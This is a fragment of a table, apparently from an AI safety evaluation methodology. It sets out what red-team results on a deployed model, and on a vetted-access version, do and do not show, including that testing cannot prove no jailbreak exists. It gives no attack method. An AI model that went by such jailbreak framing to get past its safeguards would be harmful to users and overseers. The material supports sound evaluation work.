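| Deployed system, under attack | What attackers with similar skill, time and access can get | That no jailbreak exists | Usually understates the worst case, but can overstate the danger from beginners if the testers had inside information |
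| Vetted-access version | What approved customers, or someone who steals their accounts, can do | What the public can do | Overstates harmful help from the public product |
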